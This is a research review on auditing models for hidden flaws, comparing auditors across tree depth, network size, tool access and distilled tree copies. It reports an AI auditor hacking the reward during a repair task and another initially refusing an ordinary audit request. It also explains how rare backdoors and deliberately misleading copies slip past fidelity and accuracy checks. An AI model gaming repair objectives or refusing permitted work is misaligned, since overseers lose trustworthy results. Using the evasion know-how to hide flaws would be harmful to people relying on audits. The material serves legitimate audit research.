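Shallow trees had another advantage in *Pando*, because the researchers told the auditor to describe the rule as concisely as possible and to "Use Occam's Razor". An auditor that follows these instructions will tend to propose rules with few fields, which are more likely to be right when the tree is shallow. The instructions may therefore have caused part of the fall in accuracy with depth.

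The advice was probably good on average. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving the auditor. One of its successful changes was to tell the auditor to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed. This raised accuracy by 0.6 points across the mix of depths, but the published result doesn't show whether it made the auditor worse on the deepest trees.

Language models may prefer simple rules without being told to. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, copying a single input or taking a majority vote of three. GPT-4 followed the single-input rule and switched to the majority vote only when the examples ruled out the simpler rule.

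Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested a wider range of rules in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*. They gave language models 20 examples of an invented word that described how many apples someone had, then asked whether the word applied to a new case. They measured complexity by the number of operators in the shortest description of the word's meaning, so "more than 5 and less than 10" has three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 90% for meanings with one operator to 74% for those with five. Feldman found the same pattern in people. This supports measuring a rule's complexity by its shortest description instead of the one someone happened to write.

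The correlations between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96 across four models, but each used only five averages, one for each number of operators. Averaging hides how much accuracy varied between meanings of the same complexity, and depth failed to predict this kind of variation in *Pando*.

### What the depth result leaves open

*Pando* can't show that depth is a better proxy than leaf count, average path length or the number of fields tested, because all four rank its trees in the same order. Its trees are complete, so a tree of depth *d* always has 2ᵈ leaves and an average path length of *d*, and it tests *d* fields. Learned trees are often lopsided, with a few long branches and many short ones, and the proxies rank those trees differently.

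The trees are also small. Accuracy was already close to guessing at depth four, so it could not fall much further. The result doesn't help someone choose between a tree of depth six and one of depth ten, unless the auditor gets far more examples.

Depth also affects how well a model learns its rule. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 car-buying models, their default settings worked for all 20 models at depth one but only 7 of 20 at depth four. The original training also damaged general abilities more at greater depths. On a test of conversation, the models scored about 90% as well as the untrained version at depth one and 80% at depth four.

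This damage could make deeper rules harder to recover with white-box tools or from explanations. It can't explain the decline from 94.4% to 57.2% with examples alone, because *Pando* used only inputs on which each model followed its tree. That decline is therefore the experiment's cleanest evidence about the effect of depth itself.

That decline might be much smaller if the auditor could choose its own queries. Unlike in AuditBench, another set of models with hidden behaviours, the researchers fixed the inputs so that every tool received the same evidence. But they note that random queries often miss informative branches of deeper trees.

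*Schema* (2026) gives an example of what a newer auditor can do with that choice. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra had to find a hidden rule for strings made of the letters a, b, c and d. After a few queries, it guessed that a string had to start and end with a. It then tried "ac", which was accepted, so it dropped that guess. Within twelve queries it found the right rule, that a string must contain more a's than b's. The agent could use each query to test its current guess, while the auditor in *Pando* could only use the examples it was given. This is one puzzle, and the rule is not a decision tree, so it doesn't show how much the effect of depth would shrink.

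*Pando* differs most from an audit for flaws in that none of its rules counts as a flaw. An auditor gets the same credit for discovering that a model violates its safety policy whenever logging is off as for discovering that a model favors used cars. The experiment also has no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms. A *Pando* researcher writes in a recap that he would trust the negative results more than the positive ones because the setting is so tidy.

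Like the LINT score, accuracy would hide rare backdoors. Suppose a model buys every used car except seven-seat BMWs from 2013. If all values are equally common, this backdoor affects one car in 832. An auditor who says the model buys every used car will be right about 99.9% of the time, and has about a 90% chance of a perfect score on 90 random inputs.

Best single-field accuracy would also be 99.9%, so this policy is almost as simple as possible by Wang and colleagues' measure. That measure best predicted accuracy among trees of the same depth, but it would miss this backdoor. Depth, though cruder, would at least show that the tree contains more than a rule about used cars. The tree needs six levels of yes-or-no tests instead of one, because it has to check the condition, the brand, the exact number of seats and the exact year.

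## Does model size matter when the auditor can run code?

A network's size limits an auditor much less once the auditor can run code. In the most direct test so far, an AI auditor that had only a list of weights became unreliable when the list reached 3,457 numbers. With a calculation tool, the same auditor succeeded every time on networks with up to 38,401 weights. This auditor could design its own experiments, whereas the auditors in *Pando* had ten examples they hadn't chosen.

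### Reading a network without running it

The number of weights is the usual measure of a neural network's size, and it should matter most to an auditor who reads them one by one. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this surprisingly well. Given 17,253 weights and no tools, it identified the game the network played, Breakout, with 99% confidence.

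Naming a game is much easier than understanding how the network plays it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result and found that Astra mostly reads the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board. Weights for squares where nothing ever appears stay small during training, so a person can also see the layout in a simple heatmap. The paper also tested a network trained on Whac-A-Mole. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them, which is the kind of detail an audit needs to get right.

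In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5, tested on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, did accurate arithmetic at the edges of the network and relied on its knowledge of public datasets for the rest. According to *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trained language models to read weights, the main bottleneck is carrying out a chain of dependent calculations in a single pass.

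Size would matter to an auditor working by hand, because each prediction takes about one multiplication per weight. If each multiplication takes ten tokens to write out, a network with 353 weights needs about 3,500 tokens per prediction, and one with 38,401 weights needs about 384,000. A computer can do either calculation in a fraction of a second.

The number of weights can also overstate how complicated a network is. The Breakout network that Astra wrote for Takehi and colleagues has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues had two AI models each translate a Breakout network written by Astra into a Python program without running it, though they could use code to analyse its weights. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Training usually produces networks that use nearly all their weights, so this result doesn't show that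 trained networks are as easy to translate.

### Adding a calculator

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated reading weights from running code. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict who would die within a month. Some of the networks had a planted relationship, such as a threshold in a laboratory value, and others had none. Astra had to list unexpected relationships and write a surrogate, a simple formula that reproduces the network's predictions. It worked under one of three conditions:

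- It had the weights in its prompt and no tools.
- It had a calculator that could use the weights and run the network.
- It had a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationships in networks with 353 weights but not reliably in those with 3,457. At the larger size, it correctly reported that it couldn't do the computation and used an approximation instead. With the calculator, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs on networks of 353 to 38,401 weights and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. The median run took 13 minutes.

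Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. In the 18 runs where the calculator returned only predictions, Astra estimated the strength of the relationships to within 10% of the correct values. Its surrogates had an *R*² of 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

This is close to an ideal test of model size as a proxy for complexity, because the number of weights grew about a hundredfold while the planted relationships stayed similar. A larger network trained on the same kind of patients computes much the same function, so its effective complexity hardly changes. An auditor that experiments on the function doesn't need to examine the extra weights.

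But a perfect score would hide any effect of size. The networks had 20 inputs or fewer and fairly smooth outputs, which Liu and Yang suggest may have made local details easier to recover. A planted relationship isn't necessarily a flaw, so this part of the study mostly tests whether an auditor can work out what a network does.

### One group of patients with the wrong risk

Liu and Yang tested flaw-finding on one more network. Its training data left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, so it predicted too low a risk for them. It underestimated the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a risk *p*, by 1.6, which is enough to turn a risk of 50% into 17%.

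To count as finding the flaw, an auditor had to report the right direction, at least half of the error, and a group whose overlap with the true one was at least 0.5. Overlap is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either. The last column comes from a matching network without the bias.

| Auditor | Runs that found the group | Best overlap | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
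| Astra, weights only, default instruction | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra, weights only, explicit instruction | 2 of 3 | 0.53 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra, calculator and weights | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 of 3 |
| Astra, calculator and predictions only | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Script that tries every group | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
| Script that fits a regression tree | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

The zero in the first row comes from refusals. Astra's stated reason was that it couldn't identify a biased group without a reference to compare the network with. The refusals stopped under the explicit instruction, which was to choose a sensible reference and give a best estimate. Counting refusals as failed searches would have underestimated what Astra could read from the weights.

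The evidence about a harmful flaw comes only from the biased network, which had just 209 weights, and Liu and Yang didn't repeat this audit on larger networks. The evidence that size doesn't matter therefore comes from planted relationships.

Whether something counts as a false alarm also depends on the experimenter's threshold. Astra's one false alarm was a shift of 0.53 in a group of patients, just over the 0.5 threshold. In the networks without a planted relationship, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These didn't count as false alarms because they were real wiggles in the networks and Astra gave their sizes correctly, but someone who ignored the sizes could easily mistake them for problems.

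Repairing the network was harder than finding its flaw. The auditor, Astra, was asked to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6. In all three runs, it instead hacked the reward by adding 0.8 for every patient, because this minimised the largest error for any one patient.

### Finding a broken rule and clearing a healthy network

Liu and Yang's result without tools seems to conflict with *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), in which network size was no obstacle even to an auditor without tools. Nusrat and Nusrat trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Four written rules determine which requests need a physicist, for example because the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received the rules and the weights.

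The main test had 18 flawed networks and three healthy ones, each with 433 weights and biases. In 12 of the flawed networks, one rule had no effect unless another rule also applied. Three used a spinal-cord threshold that was off by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The last three had a backdoor that let through requests with a missing body structure if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

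Claude identified the flaw in 16 of the 18, including all 15 without a backdoor. Nusrat and Nusrat then tried one of the broken rules in four larger networks, two with 1,377 parameters and two with 4,801. Claude found the flaw in all four, taking 4.5 to 7 minutes, compared with 15 to 26 minutes for the same flaw in the networks with 433 parameters.

This is probably because these flaws were visible in one place. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak first-layer weights on that rule's inputs. A simple script that looked for weak weights identified the broken rule in all 20 networks that had one, including practice networks and the larger ones. An auditor can see these weights without tracing a calculation through the network, but would have to trace one to see many of the relationships in Liu and Yang's networks. How much size matters to an auditor without a calculator may therefore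 depend on how widely the flaw is spread through the network.

Declaring a network healthy requires checking everything, and Claude was much worse at it. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers forcing an answer, and one of those took 38 minutes. It raised a false alarm on another, and its proposed repair would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong, out of about 417,000. Size should matter most in this task, but all five healthy networks had 433 parameters.

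Claude also audited eight of the flawed networks without seeing their weights, using up to 150 test requests of its own design. It found the flaw in all five networks without a backdoor, taking two to three minutes for each, and in one of the three with a backdoor. In Nusrat and Nusrat's results, this method was about as accurate as reading the weights and much faster, although Liu and Yang describe it as worse.

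The backdoors were hard to find because they rarely acted. At most about one random request in 400 meets their trigger conditions, so 150 random requests would miss them about 69% of the time. A program compared all 21 networks with the written rules on about 400,000 requests in 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. It caught the three backdoored networks even without requests that met the trigger, because those networks made hundreds of mistakes on other requests. Without trigger requests, it would have missed a backdoor that caused no other mistakes. Few audits also have the correct policy available as code.

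### Four classes of model

The stroke audit described at the start of this reference compared different classes of model. Liu and Yang used data from a large international trial to train four classes:

- A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs. Here it also had smooth curves for inputs such as age.
- A neural network also gives smooth predictions.
- Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.
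- An explainable boosting machine is a generalised additive model, like the one with the spike at age 38, and it builds its curves from small trees.

Each class had one clean model for predicting death and another for predicting death or dependency. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each, one that predicted too low a risk for a group of patients, one with a risk factor reversed and one with an implausible jump in risk. Astra audited every model with a tool that returned only predictions.

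| Class | Planted flaws found in every run | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
| Neural network | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |
| Boosted trees | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |

Overall, Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble perceiving where things are). That effect was the smallest of the eight they reversed, at 0.29 in log-odds before the reversal, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others.

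One missed flaw does not show that logistic regressions are harder to audit. If all 24 flaws had been equally likely to be the one missed, it would have fallen in this class a quarter of the time. With six flaws per class, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 44% to 97% for logistic regression and 61% to 100% for each of the other classes. To compare the classes properly, a study would need flaws that auditors miss about half the time.

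None of the flaws was rare, either. The one that affected the fewest patients, about 1% of them, reversed the effect of being unconscious. It changed their log-odds by 3.85 on average, and an auditor could expose it by switching one input on and off. Astra found it in all three runs. These results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors.

Astra's surrogates were faithful for all four classes, with an average *R*² of 0.976. They had a median of 128 terms, while an analyst's simpler formula had 42 terms and an *R*² of 0.959. But a high *R*² can hide a rare flaw, just as a high LINT score can. If a model's log-odds have a variance of 2, a flaw that shifts 1% of patients by one unit accounts for about 0.5% of that variance.

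### Why stepped models look worse

The classes differed far more in how many problems Astra reported than in whether it found the flaw. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines change their predictions only at thresholds, such as an age of 71, so their curves move in steps. The prompt defined an abrupt step without a clinical basis as a problem, and 81% of the 1,132 problems Astra reported were steps.

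If a patient's log-odds rise by 1.5 between ages 60 and 80, a logistic regression can represent the rise as a smooth curve, while a tree-based model might use ten steps of 0.15. An auditor can truthfully report all ten steps, even though together they make up the same sensible effect of age.

Liu and Yang tested the 1,089 checkable reports by measuring the model's average behaviour, and counted a report as correct only if the effect was at least 0.25 in log-odds. By this rule, 60% of the reports failed, and they then looked at why.

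| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Nearly all of the second group (409) were steps in the two kinds of tree-based model. Their median size was 0.15, which would raise a patient's risk from 20% to about 22.5%, while a planted flaw of one unit would raise it to about 40%. By this reference's definition, only the last group were clearly false alarms, and they made up 15% of the checkable reports. The others were real, though many were too small to matter.

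The order of the classes doesn't fit the usual idea of interpretability. Explainable boosting machines, which are supposed to be easy to inspect, produced more than five times as many reports as neural networks. The difference seems to have come from whether the model's output was smooth, which none of the usual simplicity proxies measures. Changing the prompt to ask only for steps above 0.25 might remove much of the difference.

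Long lists matter less if the serious problem comes first. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first. But it listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21, the first problem listed wasn't in the model. Someone who checked only the top item would catch almost every planted flaw that Astra found, but with clean models they would often investigate a problem that didn't exist.

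### When a script is enough

Liu and Yang also wrote an audit script for the stroke models. It found all 24 planted flaws, including the reversal that Astra missed, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. So even the hardest of these flaws could in principle be detected from the model's predictions.

The script had an advantage in this comparison. It was written to look for the three kinds of flaw, used a list of established risk factors and measured problems in the same way as the check. Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well either would find an unexpected kind. Hints made a large difference to people in the apartment and age-38 experiments, so naming the flaws may have helped Astra too.

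A script's workload depends on which flaws it looks for and very little on the size of the model. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs. There are 760 groups defined by the values of two inputs, and a script can test them all almost instantly. There are 9,120 groups defined by three inputs and about 189 million defined by ten. Making the network a hundred times larger would slow down each prediction but would not change the number of groups to test.

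### The size of the model and the complexity of the rule

Once an auditor can choose queries, the complexity of the hidden rule may matter more than the number of weights, but its effect can go either way. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a much older model, identify hidden programs and equations. It first saw ten random examples and could then choose up to 50 queries. Choosing queries helped less as the programs got more complex, but it helped more with the harder equations.

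Geng and colleagues link this to two kinds of mistake. When GPT-4o had only random examples, most of its failures on programs came from inventing overly complicated rules, while most of its failures on equations came from overlooking information in the examples. A complexity score could therefore predict an auditor's success with one kind of policy but be misleading for another, even when the auditor has the same tools.

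A size limit still helps an auditor who can run code if it limits how rare a flaw can be. A depth limit does this for decision trees with evenly split yes-or-no inputs, but a limit on the number of weights may not. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs and 16 hidden units has only 353 weights, yet one of those units can be set to respond to a single combination of inputs out of 1,048,576. Similarly, when Astra repaired the biased network, it set one hidden unit to respond only to women farmers over 65.

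How useful a proxy is therefore depends on what the auditor has to do by hand. The number of weights is a reasonable guide to how hard flaws are to find if the auditor has to trace calculations without tools, as program length was for the language models that looked for bugs by reading C code. It is a poor guide if the auditor can run the model, because the computer does the extra arithmetic. Tree depth can be useful in both cases, because it limits the length of each path a person has to read and the rarity of the flaws a program has to search for.

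## Does a simple copy of a policy reveal the flaws of the original?

A simple copy can reveal flaws that affect the original's everyday behaviour, but it can also leave out a rare flaw or have one that the original doesn't. This matters because many readable policies are copies, such as decision trees distilled from neural networks, and researchers use them to draw conclusions about the originals. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who read a policy, noticed something odd and then tested it. These cases link readable policies directly to real flaws, but they don't compare simpler copies with more complicated ones.

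### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used way to copy a policy into a decision tree. It uses much the same loop as Kohler and colleagues, in which the small policy acts and the network labels the states it reaches. The first tree learns from states that the network itself visits, and VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. In training, it gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. The weight of a state *s* is

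weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network expects from that state, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what it expects if it takes action *a* first. The minimum is over all actions. In the video game Pong, the weight is near zero when the ball is far away and any move will do. It is high when one wrong move would lose the point.

The weights make the trees much smaller. This table shows how many nodes a tree needed to reach a given score in Pong, where the maximum score is 21.

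| Score | With weights (VIPER) | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Even with weights, gaining the last point takes six times as many nodes. An auditor who chose the 127-node tree would have much less to read, but that tree plays slightly differently from the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't simulate deep VIPER trees, although a computer can always list the rules behind an action. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes.

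Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could check, and the larger tree took longer to check. They calculated how much a game state could change before the tree would choose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree. Both trees play perfectly, so performance doesn't explain the difference. But the check measured how stable the trees' decisions were, and neither tree had a planted flaw to find.

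### A flaw that only the copy had

To check a policy fully, Bastani and colleagues used a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The network played perfectly in tests, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER made from it. The team then used a solver to check whether the tree would always return the ball within 40 steps if the ball started in the top half of the screen.

The solver found a counterexample instead. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found two fixes. They could add one test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in this situation, or make the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

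Here the small policy made the audit easier, since the solver found a flaw that ordinary play had not revealed. But the original network did not miss this ball. Copying the network introduced the flaw, so reporting it as a flaw in the network would be a false alarm. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network misses other balls. The proof is useful to someone who plans to use the tree, but it doesn't establish anything about the network.

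A copy can also share the original's faults. In a pole-balancing task, the network and the tree copied from it both earned a perfect score, which only required keeping the pole above a certain height. But neither was stable, meaning neither reliably brought the pole to rest upright. Bastani and colleagues got a stable tree by copying a different controller.

### Three flaws that people found by reading

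*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-based model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. Doctors consulted by the team thought the pattern was real, because patients with asthma reach hospital sooner and get more intensive care. But a hospital relying on a model that rated these patients as low-risk might have sent them home.

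The rules were not a copy of the network. The team had trained both on the same data and assumed the network had learned the same pattern. They decided not to use the network, largely because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

They were probably right to worry. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later trained a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It had 56 terms, some of which combined two inputs. The model's charts showed the asthma pattern again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. According to Caruana, the old rule-based model had not learned the chest-pain pattern. In this case, the more accurate of the two readable models revealed more flaws. But the study was not designed to compare models of different sizes, and the two models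 differed in other ways.

Caruana also notes that the asthma pattern would be correct for an insurer who wants to predict costs, so whether it is a flaw depends on the model's use.

The second case comes from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on the positions of objects and the distances between them, then used VIPER to copy it into a decision tree. They traced one of the tree's decisions and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then discovered that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99.

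To test this, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle. The tree's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary deep networks that had learned from the screen image. Maps of what these networks paid attention to had looked reasonable, highlighting the ball and both paddles. The researchers fixed the problem by leaving the opponent out of the agent's inputs.

They also describe a reward hack in the game Kangaroo, where the agent stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys because this earns more points than climbing up to rescue the joey. Anyone could see this by watching a game, without reading a tree.

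Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found a flaw in a decision tree that their method, SYMPOL, had trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than by copying another policy. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and the goal and lava were always in the same places. It reached the goal every time. When the researchers read the tree, they saw that it had learned only to follow the wall and not step into lava. They moved the goal and lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck. Training with random positions fixed this.

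In all three cases, the people who found the flaw were working on the models themselves. Marton and colleagues also chose a task that its designers had built to expose this kind of mistake. None of these cases tested whether auditors who didn't know about the flaw would find it more easily in a smaller model. The published cases are probably also unrepresentative, because researchers who read a tree and miss its flaw have nothing to report.

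The three flaws came from the data or the training environment, so any model trained there could pick them up. This is why a set of rules could point to flaws in a network that it didn't copy. But if an attacker puts a backdoor into one network, a separate model trained on clean data won't contain it, so the auditor needs a faithful copy of that network.

### Agreeing on 99.9% of states

Small copies are often not very faithful. Marton and colleagues compared neural networks with trees distilled from them and with trees trained directly by SYMPOL. The first three rows of this table give average scores (higher is better), and the last row gives the average number of nodes across all their tasks.

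| | Network | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing on the moon | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Nodes | | 60 | 292 | 51 |

In the pendulum and landing tasks, the copies clearly behave differently from the network, so reading them would be a poor way to audit it. The deeper copies are closer to the network but have almost five times as many nodes. Training a tree directly avoids the problem only if people use the tree instead of the network, which in the landing task would mean accepting a much worse policy.

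The usual measure of a copy's quality is its fidelity. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, define it as the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree:

fidelity = 1 − P(copy ≠ original).

Like a LINT score, fidelity can hide a rare flaw. If a backdoor acts in 0.1% of ordinary states, a copy that misses only the backdoor has a fidelity of 99.9%. A copy that includes the backdoor but sets a threshold slightly wrong might disagree with the network in 0.5% of states, for a fidelity of 99.5%. Someone choosing between them by fidelity would pick the copy without the backdoor. If the trigger never came up in the test states, that copy would have a fidelity of 100%.

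Penalising size makes this worse. A common method is to choose the tree with the lowest value of

share of inputs it gets wrong + *α* × number of leaves,

where *α* is the penalty per leaf. Take the earlier tree with 16 leaves and a backdoor behind ten extra tests. The backdoor adds ten leaves but affects only one input in 16,384. With a penalty of 0.0001 per leaf, keeping it costs 0.001 and reduces the error by only 0.00006, so the copy will leave it out. The copy then has 16 leaves instead of 26 and a fidelity of 99.994%. It has a better simplicity score precisely because it lacks the flaw. The other flaw in that example, a single leaf with the wrong output, affects one input in 16 and would survive the penalty.

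A minimum leaf size has a similar effect. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) uses trees with at least 50 training examples in each leaf. If an auditor followed this rule when training a copy on 10,000 recorded states, a backdoor that acted in ten of them could not have its own leaf.

VIPER's weights could help. If a state with the trigger had 100 times the weight of an ordinary state, the backdoor's share of the training data would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. But the weights depend on the network's own estimates of how much the choice of action matters in each state, and a trigger that never appears in the records gets no weight.

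Fidelity can also hide larger weaknesses. Nemecek and colleagues describe a tree with good overall accuracy but one leaf that is right only 57.1% of the time on new data. By training for the accuracy of the worst leaf, they produced a tree with similar overall accuracy whose worst leaf was right 86.5% of the time. An auditor could similarly measure how often each leaf of a copy agrees with the original. This would reveal broad disagreements but not a narrow backdoor. In the 16-leaf example, the leaf that should contain the backdoor still agrees with the original on 1,023 of every 1,024 inputs that reach it.

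Another option is to change the original network so that small trees can copy it more closely. Schaaf and colleagues do this by training networks with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and makes the remaining ones depend on different inputs. This helps developers who want their network to be easy to audit, but an auditor who receives a finished network can't use it.

### When a perfect copy misleads

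Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that someone can deliberately remove a flaw from a copy. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced rules that imitated it closely without mentioning either. The rules used acceptable information, such as whether the defendant had been in jail before. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw these rules than if they saw the model itself.

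They also proved that a copy with perfect fidelity can still mislead people. When two inputs always vary together, the copy can use one while the original uses the other, and no ordinary test case will show the difference. This could easily have happened in Pong, where the opponent's paddle is almost always level with the ball. A tree that followed the ball would have agreed with the network nearly all the time. Delfosse and colleagues would then have read a tree that played for the right reasons, while the network would still have failed when they hid the opponent.

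Lakkaraju and Bastani therefore provide evidence that a planted flaw can disappear from a readable copy, but they were trying to make it disappear. To find out how often this happens by accident, researchers would need to plant the same flaw in many networks, distil each network into trees of several sizes, and measure how often each tree reproduces the flaw when the trigger is present. A tree's fidelity score on ordinary inputs doesn't measure this.

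### Spotting a faulty agent without reading it

An auditor can also look at selected examples of what a policy does instead of copying it. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested this by training two agents to play the game Space Invaders, a normal one and one deliberately flawed so that it couldn't see its own ship. The flawed agent trained for longer, so the two had almost the same average score.

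The researchers first had to find a flaw that wasn't obvious. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. Removing the barriers from the agent's view made no difference, because the agent learned where they were.

Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent, then said which agent had a malfunction and which of four kinds of object it couldn't see. Next, they looked at 20 moments from the games, each paired with a similar image in which the agent would have acted differently, with the changes highlighted. For half the participants, a generative model made the paired images. The other half saw the most similar real moment in which the agent had acted differently.

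| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images: found the faulty agent | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Generated images: named the exact flaw | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real moments: found the faulty agent | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The detection rate rose from 57% to 90% with the generated images, which never moved the faulty agent's ship. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which describes a later way to generate such images, found the same pattern. The real moments sometimes showed the ship in a different place, which hid the flaw. The fall in that group was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the other group didn't improve just because they had a second look. (The paper also says that both kinds of image helped significantly, which doesn't fit these counts.)

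Before they saw the generated images, none of the 30 people in that group named the right object. Random guesses among the four would have been right about seven times, so the videos seem to have led people to the wrong explanation.

The networks were the same before and after, so simplicity didn't cause the improvement. The task was also easier than a real audit because participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty and that the fault was in its sensors. The experiment therefore couldn't measure false alarms when neither agent was faulty.

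In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) had less success with short videos of Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One of their three agents played well. Another was too cautious because it detected cars from too far away. The third never jumped onto the logs in the river because it had received such a large penalty for drowning. The researchers chose clips in 11 ways, such as showing common situations or moments when the agent was uncertain, and analysed answers from 77 people.

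None of the methods for choosing clips gave people a correct picture of all three agents. Mixing every kind of clip did poorly and left people the least confident. Pairing opposites, such as clips of common and rare situations, worked best.

People had particular trouble with the agent that avoided water. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was the river. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that its behaviour was too limited for the clips to show anything distinctive. If so, simple behaviour can make a flaw harder to diagnose from examples. The scoring may also have been unfair, because it compared people's answers with where each agent died. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and someone who correctly said that it needed practice there would have lost marks.

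All three agents observed only four facts at a time, each with six possible values, so a complete table of each policy would have at most 1,296 rows. A program could have compared these tables instantly, but the participants had only the clips.

### EvalXRL, a planned test of repairs

Rachum and colleagues want to build on these two studies with EvalXRL, the benchmark described at the start of this reference. An AI coding agent will receive a faulty policy, its training code and one explanation method. The agent can use the method repeatedly to test its ideas before submitting a repair. They plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method. They had not yet run the pilot when the paper came out in August 2026.

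EvalXRL's planned methods include extracting a tree with VIPER, though probably not in the first round. EvalXRL could then show whether reading a copy helps an auditor repair the original. Including trees of several depths as separate methods would also test whether simpler copies help more. The researchers predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

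Their treasure-hunting task shows how this could happen with a tree. The agent moves around a grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. One planned fault makes the agent short-sighted by multiplying a reward's value by 0.3 for each step of delay, instead of 0.99. If a large treasure is two steps further away than a small one, its relative value is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 points, compared with 1 for the small one, so the agent takes the small one. Another fault cuts the reward for a large treasure to 1.5 points. A third is a reward hack in which a penalty for each step encourages the agent to stay near small treasures.

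All three faults produce an agent that settles for small treasures, so its tree could look much the same whichever fault caused it. An auditor who read the tree perfectly could see that something was wrong, but would still have to look at the training code to find out what to fix.

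## What decides success in audits of large language models?

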